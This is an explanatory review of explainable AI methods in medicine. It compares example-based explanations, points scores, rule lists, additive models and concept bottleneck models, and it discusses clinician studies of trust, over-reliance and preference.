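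They were right 79% of the time. With neighbours from an ordinary network they were right 64% of the time, no better than with randomly chosen images (66%). The ordinary network was 97% accurate by itself, so a very accurate model can still retrieve useless examples. Radiologists may see different similarities from the public, so developers of a clinical system should collect similarity judgements from its intended users.

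In Proto-Caps, a network for classifying lung nodules, each prototype illustrates one feature that radiologists already use, such as roundness or a sharp edge, so readers can see what is being compared. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced the network, suggested that these prototypes could help people detect wrong classifications.

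A later test with six radiologists found the opposite. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) showed them 36 nodules, half with wrong predictions. The radiologists did best with both feature scores and prototypes when the prediction was right, but when it was wrong, they did worse with both than with no explanation, and their confidence in the model tended to rise. Scores alone made little difference to their accuracy on the wrong predictions. The study was small and used flat images instead of the adjustable three-dimensional scans radiologists normally use.

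### What contrary cases add

Examples can make a wrong prediction convincing, partly because many systems show only cases that agree with it. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tested a classifier that chooses the most common class among the 20 nearest images, but users saw at most five images, all from the chosen class. If a similar system for skin lesions found 11 malignant neighbours and 9 benign ones, the doctor would see five malignant lesions and no benign ones.

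Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how the choice of examples affects users' judgments in *PCNN*. Sixty people without special training judged whether an AI had correctly named the bird in a photograph. One group saw five examples of the predicted species, and the other saw one example from each of the five most likely species.

| | Five examples of the predicted species | One from each of five likely species |
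|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22% | 49% |
| Right predictions accepted | 91% | 80% |
| Correct judgements overall | 55% | 65% |

Contrary cases more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but also made them reject more correct answers. The overall gain depends on the study's design, in which half the predictions were wrong, whereas the AI's real accuracy was 89%. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, contrary cases would help them catch about 3 more errors in every 100 predictions, but would also make them reject about 10 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile for a cancer check, where rejecting a result leads to a second look and missing an error leads to a missed tumour. It would not be worthwhile for a routine alert that is nearly always right.

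Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of support. "Neutral" support shows the nearest case from each class, while "persuasive" support shows the nearest case from the predicted class and the most distant case from the other class. Persuasive support raised accuracy on the X-rays to 90%, because the network was nearly always right. Liu and colleagues advise against using it in practice, since it would push people towards the network's mistakes just as strongly. Neutral support also lets the reader judge before seeing a prediction, and is one of several ways to present evidence for and against a diagnosis.

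In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw an image's nearest neighbours were better at predicting whether a classifier would label it correctly. But the neighbours also seemed to change how people classified the image themselves.

Most patients with a 25% risk stay well, so a contrary case does not mean that the model's risk estimate is wrong. A fair display for the invented patient would include A, B and C, show how many people had each outcome, and mark where each person differs from the patient. The doctor could then see that C did not smoke, and that B smoked but had no heart attack or stroke.

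### Rare diseases

A hospital with 20,000 patient records would have about 20 patients with a disease that affects one in 1,000. A search for 50 neighbours would have to include at least 30 people without it. The encoding can make this worse. An encoding learned without diagnoses may fail to keep patients with a rare disease together, while one trained on diagnoses may merge small groups that differ from each other (*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, 2026). The software should therefore have a maximum distance and display "no close cases" when no patient falls within it.

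Prototype networks usually need many labelled examples of each disease. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this need by first learning recurring patterns from unlabelled heart recordings and then assigning them to diagnoses. With as few as 256 labelled recordings, it outperformed prototype networks trained on labels from the start. People also rated its prototypes and explanations more favourably. Each prototype must still come from a real recording with the diagnosis, so the method cannot explain a disease that is missing from the data.

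### Other patients' privacy

Examples are the only form of explanation that shows one patient's data to someone dealing with another patient. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as prototypes so that doctors can look at their medical records. Showing these records also puts the patients' privacy at risk. Removing names may not be enough, since *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (2023) cites research in which neural networks re-identified people from their chest X-rays. Patients with rare diseases are easier to recognise, and a search for cases like theirs will repeatedly return the same few people.

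*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered image to remain understandable to a person, conceal the patient's identity, and keep the evidence for the diagnosis. These requirements can conflict, because an unusual feature may both support the diagnosis and identify the patient. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) generates artificial chest X-rays instead, but says they must not resemble the training images too closely.

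An artificial patient also has no later history, so the doctor cannot see an outcome. To protect privacy, a hospital could show only outcome totals for real patients whose records resemble the artificial one, such as "13 of 50 similar patients had a heart attack or stroke". Totals from very small groups can still identify someone, so the hospital would need a minimum group size.

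## Models simple enough to read directly

Readable models don't need a second algorithm to explain them. Points scores, short rule lists and additive models suit patient records. Concept bottleneck models extend the idea to images by first identifying clinical signs and then predicting a diagnosis from them.

### Points scores

Physicians have developed hundreds of points scores, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The invented model can be converted into one. Ten years of age add 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 to the log-odds, 35 mmHg of systolic pressure add 35 × 0.02 = 0.7, and smoking adds 0.7, so each is worth one point. A 50-year-old non-smoker with a systolic pressure of 115 mmHg scores zero.

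| Points | Log-odds | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 1 | −2.5 | 8% |
| 2 | −1.8 | 14% |
| 3 | −1.1 | 25% |

The patient gets one point for being 60, one for a blood pressure of 150 and one for smoking. Three points mean a risk of 25%, as in the formula, and two would mean a risk below the 20% treatment threshold. The explanation always matches the model because the score is the model. Although each point counts equally in the score, the first raises the risk by about 4 percentage points and the third by about 11.

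Rounding to whole points loses some information. If the score gives a point only for a full 35 mmHg, a reading of 149 earns no point and the patient's result drops to 14%, although the formula still gives 25%. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) gives this loss as one reason points scores predict less accurately than the models they are based on. Smaller steps reduce the loss but make the table longer.

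### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader tries in order. One for the invented clinic might be:

1. If the patient smokes, is 60 or over and has a pressure of 136 or more, offer treatment.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or over and has a pressure of 136 or more, offer treatment.
3. Otherwise, do not.

A decision tree asks similar questions in branches, and each patient follows a single path through it. In early medical systems such as MYCIN, experts wrote the rules by hand, which made the systems hard to extend, according to *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026). An algorithm can instead learn the rules from data. Rudin describes the task as finding the model f with the lowest value of:

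share of training cases that f gets wrong + λ × size of f

For a rule list, the size is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the CORELS algorithm uses theorems to exclude most of them. On criminal records from Florida, it produced three rules about age, sex and previous offences. They predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

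### How Anchors differs

Anchors, the method behind Brown and colleagues' four-condition rule, produces similar statements, but for a black box and one patient at a time. It comes from the researchers who developed LIME, and it builds a rule step by step:

1. The software lists conditions that the patient meets, such as "smoker" or "60 or over".
2. For each condition, it makes many altered patients who also meet it, fills in their other values from a background sample, and runs the black box on them.
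3. It calculates the rule's precision, which is the share of altered patients who get the same result as the real one.
4. It keeps the most promising rules and adds further conditions until the precision very probably exceeds a target, such as 95%. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most people.

Suppose the software treats the invented formula as a black box, and 45% of the altered patients who smoke and are 60 or over still qualify for treatment. Adding the condition "pressure of 136 or more" raises this percentage, the precision, to 100%, so the search stops.

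The anchor now has the same wording as the first rule in the clinic's list, but it supports a different conclusion. A 55-year-old smoker with a pressure of 180 meets none of the rules in the list, so a clinic using the list would not offer treatment. The anchor does not determine this person's result, and the formula gives a risk of 30%. Even if clinicians like such a rule, they cannot apply it to the next patient as if it were the model. The anchor's precision also depends on how the software generates the altered patients, some of whom may be as unrealistic as those that SHAP creates.

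### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces the fixed weights of the invented formula with curves:

z = b + f₁(age) + f₂(pressure) + f₃(smoking)

Here b is a constant, and the software learns each f from data. Each f is a curve, except the one for smoking, which is a pair of values. The curve for blood pressure could stay flat up to 120 and then climb, which a single weight cannot express. The invented formula is the special case where the curves are straight lines. A doctor can look up a patient's value on each curve, read off its contribution and add up the results.

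The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is a leading version of the generalized additive model, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and smoking together. These terms improve accuracy, but each is plotted as a surface instead of a curve, which is harder to read.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

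In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule learner trained on the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted patients with asthma promptly, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, removing the care that had kept their risk low. The team chose logistic regression over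 the neural network because the network might have learned the same pattern, or others nobody had noticed.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to pneumonia with an additive model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Asthma has its own term in the sum, so a doctor could see that the term was negative, and the developers could remove it without retraining the rest. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana reports that such patterns had kept more complex models from being used.

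Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, since the pattern held for them too. Doctors could spot it because the model was readable and they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Even in a readable model, a wrong curve for an unfamiliar blood test might look reasonable.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell which cases it gets wrong.

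This is a strong objection to methods that imitate a model, such as LIME. It has less force against a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can confirm by running the model on the changed data. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the result with facts outside the database. With the points score, a doctor can see that family history is missing. If studies suggest that it matters about as much as smoking, adding a fourth point for it would bring the risk to 40%, though somebody should test that adjustment before clinics rely on it.

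Long lists of inputs also lead to more mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 inputs will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three inputs.

Rudin calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, a myth for tabular data whose columns already mean something, such as age or creatinine. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well a readable model does on the same task.

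Rudin accepts that readable models can take more work. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) found this with a score for the risk of falls in hospital. The score needed clinical knowledge at the start, while the black-box model came ready-made but needed specialists to run and maintain it.

### Accuracy on recent clinical data

One of the largest recent comparisons, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), supports Rudin on tabular data. It compared ten kinds of model trained on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The table shows the AUC for five of these models.

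| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two inputs that follow from heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| Neural network | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| TabICL (a large pretrained model for tables) | 0.893 | 0.844 |

The two inputs were a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Doctors often record these because a patient already has heart trouble, so they partly reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Removing them lowered every model's performance by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

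Because the boosting machine's contributions are exact, the researchers could use them to check the post-hoc methods. They ran SHAP and LIME on the machine as if it were a black box and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking. SHAP's rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of sample count, and its top ten included only about six of the true top ten. These rankings were for the whole model, so they do not show how accurate the methods are for a single patient.

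Editing the model was less straightforward than in the pneumonia example. At the chosen threshold, the model found 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex closed only about two-thirds of the gap, because other inputs carried some of the same information. A further adjustment for each sex closed nearly all of it. Setting separate thresholds for men and women was just as effective and also worked for XGBoost, so the advantage of editing is that outsiders can inspect what changed.

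The survey asked about past heart attacks, so these results may not carry over to predicting future ones. Readable models are also less accurate than black boxes on some tasks. *RegScore* (2025) introduced a points score that estimates the measurement used to diagnose pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the lungs' arteries. The score classified patients better than other scores did, but estimated the measurement less accurately than a black box. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to tying the predictions to tabular data.

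### Naming the signs in an image

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's position. Nobody can write a useful points score from a million individual pixels, so a network has to learn its own features. Rudin acknowledges the large gains from deep learning in vision, but argues that some readability can still be built into a network.

A concept bottleneck model makes a diagnosis in two steps. It first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as "grey patterns" in a mole, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. A clinician who disagrees with a concept can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

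*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for telling melanoma from harmless moles. Fourteen dermatologists marked the relevant signs on 3,611 images, and a network learned to detect them. The system diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma signs. It listed the signs on screen and outlined them on the image. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles it classified correctly, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network.

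The researchers then had 116 clinicians diagnose moles in three phases.

| | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's prediction made clinicians more accurate, but adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further. With the explanation, their trust in the AI's decisions still rose by 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. They also agreed with wrong predictions more often. That increase could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the extra trust was well placed. Clinicians also trusted the system no less when it displayed low certainty.

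The system's most common reason for calling a mole harmless was "melanoma simulator", because one of the dermatologists had chosen that label for most of the harmless moles. Many participants disagreed with it. A named concept therefore reflects the habits of whoever labelled the data. In the preprint of the same paper, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) also accept that limiting a network to signs that people recognise may stop it from using patterns they do not see.

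A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. This time the screen showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, which the researchers suggest was less confusing. But the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanation second, so familiarity may have contributed to the improvement.

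The explanations did not save effort. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their gaze settled on an average of 17 points with explanations, compared with 14 with predictions alone. When they disagreed, the averages were 23 and 20.

For the 2025 system, the researchers also separated the diagnosis output from the output for the signs so that they could train on images without marked signs. Users could not see this change, but it means that the diagnosis no longer depends on the signs alone. If a clinician rejects one of exactly two melanoma signs, the diagnosis may still stand, whereas in the 2024 system it would not.

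### Leakage: hidden information in the concepts

Even a strict bottleneck can let other information through. Suppose a network gives "grey patterns" a score of 0.9 when a ruler lies beside the mole and 0.7 when there is no ruler. Both scores mean "present", so the concept looks accurate. If doctors mostly use rulers for suspicious moles, the second step can learn to associate 0.9 with melanoma. The explanation then lists "grey patterns", although the ruler changed the prediction.

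Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind by comparing how much two things reveal about the diagnosis:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's version of it, Y is the diagnosis and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Leakage occurs when the network's version reveals more about the diagnosis than the true concept does. The paper also counts connections that bypass the concepts as a route for leakage.

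Leakage is difficult to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer. If the model still predicts well from them, they must contain other information. One remedy is to pass on each concept only as "present" or "absent", which would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models of this kind, and the 2024 melanoma system's count of detected signs works similarly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage still remains. In the mole example, the network could report "grey patterns" as present whenever it detects a ruler.

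A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage only because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. Developers should therefore also edit the concepts by hand and check that the diagnosis changes.

### Systems that record their rules

Several systems from 2026 apply written rules to each patient and record every step. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes one for dengue, malaria and influenza. Each step lists the facts used, the rule, the conclusion and the reason. The system recommends a test only if the relevant result is missing and a written policy lists that test for the disease.

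The record has to separate a missing result from an incomplete one. When Das and colleagues deliberately merged such categories, the recommendations changed in 20 of 90 cases, and 10 cases lost a recommendation for urgent review. Their checker caught all 450 faults they planted in the records. These tests show that the records are consistent, but not that the rules are medically right or that doctors decide better with them. Clinicians had reviewed the recommendation policy but not the rest of the system's medical knowledge.

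Keeping such records does not have to reduce accuracy. In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), a language model found 57% of emergencies when given a list of danger signs and 84% when given structured rules. A version that also made its use of the rules traceable found 81%, and the difference between 84% and 81% could be due to chance.

When a language model reads the patient's notes, the record can still rest on an unexplained judgement. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a guideline system in which a language model decides whether each clinical condition holds and ordinary code applies the rules. A doctor can follow every rule from those decisions to the recommendation, but would have to check the notes to see whether the decisions were right.

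## What clinicians understand and prefer

Two publications from 2026 support different forms of explanation. Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians to rate three forms of explanation for a model that reads patient records, and recommend attributions as the main one. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of models that read images. They found the most consistently positive results for example-based explanations, in which they include counterfactuals.

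### Thirty-nine clinicians rate three forms

Brown and colleagues recruited 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role, from two American academic health systems. Each participant judged five synthetic patients, built from real records, whom the model had put at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care. For each patient:

1. The participant saw a table of 13 of the model's inputs over time and ranked the five that best indicated the danger.
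2. The participant saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time and in random order.
3. After each explanation, the participant could change the ranking. They then rated whether it had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself.

A final questionnaire asked about each form in general. The scores in the table run from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), except for the count of changed rankings.

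| Measure | When | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in the prediction | Each case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | At the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Better understanding of the model | Each case | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| | At the end | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Understood the explanation | Each case | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | At the end | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Inputs moved in the ranking | Each case | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
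| Felt influenced by the explanation | At the end | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Attribution led significantly on all four measures in the case-by-case ratings, but only on influence in the final questionnaire. The final comparison had far less data, because participants rated each form five times during the cases and only once afterwards. Attribution's adjusted lead in trust was no smaller at the end, at 0.24 points compared with about 0.2 during the cases. The gap in reported understanding between attributions and rules, however, had nearly closed by the end.

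The differences are small either way. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the step from "neutral" to "agree somewhat", and every average rating in the table lies between those two answers. Even with an attribution, fewer than one input moved in the ranking on average.

Two details of the study design also favored attributions. The attribution screen showed the five highest-scoring inputs and every other input that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. For the influence measure, participants ranked inputs by importance, which is the information an attribution supplies.

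In the published example of a counterfactual, the software replaced the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply with healthier recordings. Nurses already know that a patient with better vital signs would be in less danger, which may be why 15 of the 23 written comments on counterfactuals were negative and only four were positive. For attributions, 15 of 24 comments were positive.

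Participants still saw a use for counterfactuals. Eighteen of the 39 wanted several forms of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number that included attributions. Seven wanted all three forms. Most participants also wanted each form kept short. Thirty of 39 preferred the top few attribution scores to the full list, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a complete one.

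Physicians rated explanations as more important after the survey (1.89) than before it (1.50), while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

### What the imaging review counted

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which health professionals had evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used attributions, mostly heat maps. Eleven used example-based explanations, six used named concepts, four used built-in explanations, two showed the model's uncertainty and one used rules. Some studies tested more than one form.

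Most of the studies were weak. The median number of evaluators was 10, and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and eight at low risk (these figures add up to 52, so they contain a small error). They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however good its design.

The next table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

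| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table gives large and small experiments equal weight. "Positive" is also an odd label in the preference row, where it mostly means that clinicians had a clear favourite.

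Safety here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Only 11 studies considered it, and six of them tested it directly. Only two results were positive, and both came from displays designed to counter over-reliance. One display gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other gave 16 clinicians similar cases to compare. Much of the review's argument for examples relies on these two studies.

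The review is less even-handed with the negative results. In its discussion of attributions and over-reliance, it cites Gallée and colleagues' test with six radiologists, but the explanations in that test were prototypes and scores for named features. It also cites *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, in which ten clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though some of its predictions were deliberately wrong. But that figure covers all three explanation formats: SHAP, a decision-tree explanation and a Bayesian network (a readable model of how probabilities depend on one another). Neither result shows that attributions are worse than examples, and the radiologists' results count against prototypes.

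### The strongest study tested the public

Ud Din and colleagues describe *GANterfactual*, published in 2022, as the most rigorous evaluation in their review. *GANterfactual* calculated the sample size it needed in advance and randomly assigned 118 participants to one of three explanations of a pneumonia detector. One group saw counterfactual X-rays, another saw the image regions that LIME scored highest, and the third saw heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

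Each participant diagnosed 12 X-rays, half of which the AI had misclassified, and guessed the AI's diagnosis after giving their own. Those shown counterfactuals guessed correctly far more often than those shown LIME or LRP, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also described the AI's reasoning more accurately and were more satisfied with the explanations.

In the original study, participants trusted the AI more with counterfactuals than with LRP, but the difference from LIME was not significant. The LIME group's trust may have been unjustified, since they understood the AI much less well. The review's claim that counterfactuals did best on every measure, including trust, goes further than these results.

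A more serious problem for the review is that only eight of the study's 118 participants had any experience in health care. The researchers recruited all 118 through Clickworker, an online platform for paid tasks. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not experts and that this limits what can be concluded about clinics from the study. They still count all 118 among their 861 clinicians, about 14% of the total.

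The results could easily be different for radiologists. Counterfactuals helped most when participants had to guess the AI's answer, which the altered image nearly reveals. If the lungs look clearer in the counterfactual, the AI almost certainly classified the original as pneumonia, whereas a heat map may highlight the same part of the lung whichever answer the AI gave. In a clinic, radiologists don't need to guess the AI's answer because it is already on the screen.

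The researchers expected counterfactuals to help most when people cannot interpret a highlighted area, but radiologists often can. The researchers also made the changes in the images strong so that untrained people would notice them, and warned that experts might find them exaggerated. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explaining an X-ray to a patient than to a doctor.

### Why the two results differ

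The type of data probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In a patient record, an attribution names the input, such as breathing rate, whereas a heat map shows only a location in the image. But a clinician can learn more from a counterfactual that redraws an X-ray than from one that lists healthier vital signs. Attributions could therefore suit records better, and examples could suit images better. Ud Din and colleagues excluded models that use only records, so their review cannot contradict what Brown and colleagues found about records.

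Results also vary within imaging. The review describes a study in which ten radiologists gave poor ratings to attribution maps for prostate MRI, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. In a separate study of the same task, seven radiologists responded well to explanations based on named concepts. In the largest study of this kind, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. These explanations referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality.

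The choice of method matters too. Brown and colleagues used one method for each form, with its default settings, and they accept that a low score may reflect the method rather than the form. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and Festor, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its online study, each participant saw predictions with no explanation, with importance scores, with a single-point counterfactual and with an interval counterfactual. For the invented patient, a single-point counterfactual would be "with a pressure of 135, the risk would fall below 20%," and an interval counterfactual would be "with any pressure of 135 or lower, it would fall below 20%."

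Röber and colleagues found that interval counterfactuals improved understanding and trust more than any other explanation they tested, including importance scores. Single-point counterfactuals were not clearly better than no explanation. If the researchers had tested only single points, they might have concluded that counterfactuals do not work.

Brown and colleagues mostly collected opinions, while many of the imaging studies measured diagnoses. The opinions reported in the two publications largely agree. Among the studies that Ud Din and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for clarity and trust, and 31 clinical geneticists were similarly positive about heat maps of faces. Ud Din and colleagues' doubts about attributions concern accuracy and over-reliance, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

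### Feeling that one understands

Clinicians' reports of their own understanding need to be checked separately. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output and often overestimated their understanding. Nicolson and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

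Brown and colleagues' participants may have overestimated their understanding in the same way, since nobody tested whether they had read the explanations correctly. Such a test is feasible, as *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) tested whether 30 clinicians could interpret a sepsis tool's SHAP values, using eight structured assessments for each clinician.

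In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, but several found the axis labels and units unclear. One said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared up the confusion. Many participants also liked the charts because the top inputs matched their clinical experience, which suggests only that the explanations are plausible.

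Clinicians can also prefer an explanation that has little connection to the model. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, the 32 participants compared four ways of explaining a model that read admission notes and predicted death in hospital:

| Explanation | What participants saw | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Written rationale | Three reasons for the prediction and three against, written by GPT-4 | First choice of 15 participants |
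| LIME | Words highlighted by how much they affected the prediction | First choice of 12 |
| Similar patients | Three past patients with the predicted outcome | Least preferred for real clinical use |
| Attention | Words highlighted by the network's internal weights | First choice of none |

The researchers gave GPT-4 the note and another model's prediction and asked it for reasons, so the favourite explanation could not show which words the prediction model had relied on. The attention highlights came directly from the prediction model, but they often marked words such as "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that the highlights had little to do with the outcome. Clinicians had good reason to dislike these highlights, but a developer might learn more from them than from a fluent rationale.

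More participants said that examples of similar patients increased trust than said so of either kind of highlighting, but few wanted to use these examples at work. Their reluctance may be partly due to the display, since readers had to compare the current patient's note with three others. All three past patients had the outcome that the model predicted, so part of the added trust may have come from leaving out contrary cases.

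Preferences changed with the time available. One participant said that highlights save time, but a written rationale gives more depth when there is time to read it. The researchers therefore suggest brief displays for intensive care or surgery and fuller ones for care after an operation. Participants also wanted the rationales to include confidence levels and references to treatment guidelines.

### The same form in a different format

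One way to compare types of explanation separately from their presentation is to write them all in the same style. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) took this approach. Eight physicians read ten cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness because of an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. For each case, software filled in sentence templates to give an attribution ("because these two features are present, the diagnosis is probably X"), a counterfactual ("if these features were different, it would probably be Y") or an argument for ruling out the other diagnoses.

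The physicians still found attributions the clearest and most plausible. But the attributions gave two features in one sentence, while the other two forms needed a sentence for each alternative diagnosis. Also, when LIME picked a feature that medical experts did not consider relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked feature that the experts accepted. This made the attributions more plausible but less faithful, so it is unsurprising that physicians found them convincing.

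Most of the physicians would not have used any of the three forms to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they objected that they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also found it unnatural to get the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. When they explained cases themselves, they most often said that the case was typical of the diagnosis, and next most often ruled out the alternatives. Yet they gave low ratings to the software's explanations that ruled out alternatives. Liedeker and colleagues think the arguments were too general, so more detail about the individual patient might have helped.

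Explaining a result in clinical language can change what doctors do with it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three versions of a decision-support system's output: results alone, results with SHAP, and a version with a clinical explanation. The participants, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery, made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the output. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either of the other versions. Those who accepted it more also tended to report greater trust and satisfaction and to find the system easier to use.

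For the invented patient, a doctor would have to turn the three scores in a SHAP chart into a medical reason. A clinical explanation could read, "This patient's risk is above the treatment threshold mainly because of age, smoking and a systolic pressure of 150." But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right, because a well-written explanation of a wrong recommendation could do more harm than a confusing chart.

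An earlier study, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), found that adding an explanation did not significantly increase clinicians' satisfaction, trust or understanding compared with the system's output alone. However, the more strongly clinicians wanted to know which inputs had contributed, the less helpful they found the output alone for making safe decisions. The average result could therefore hide a benefit of explanations for these clinicians.

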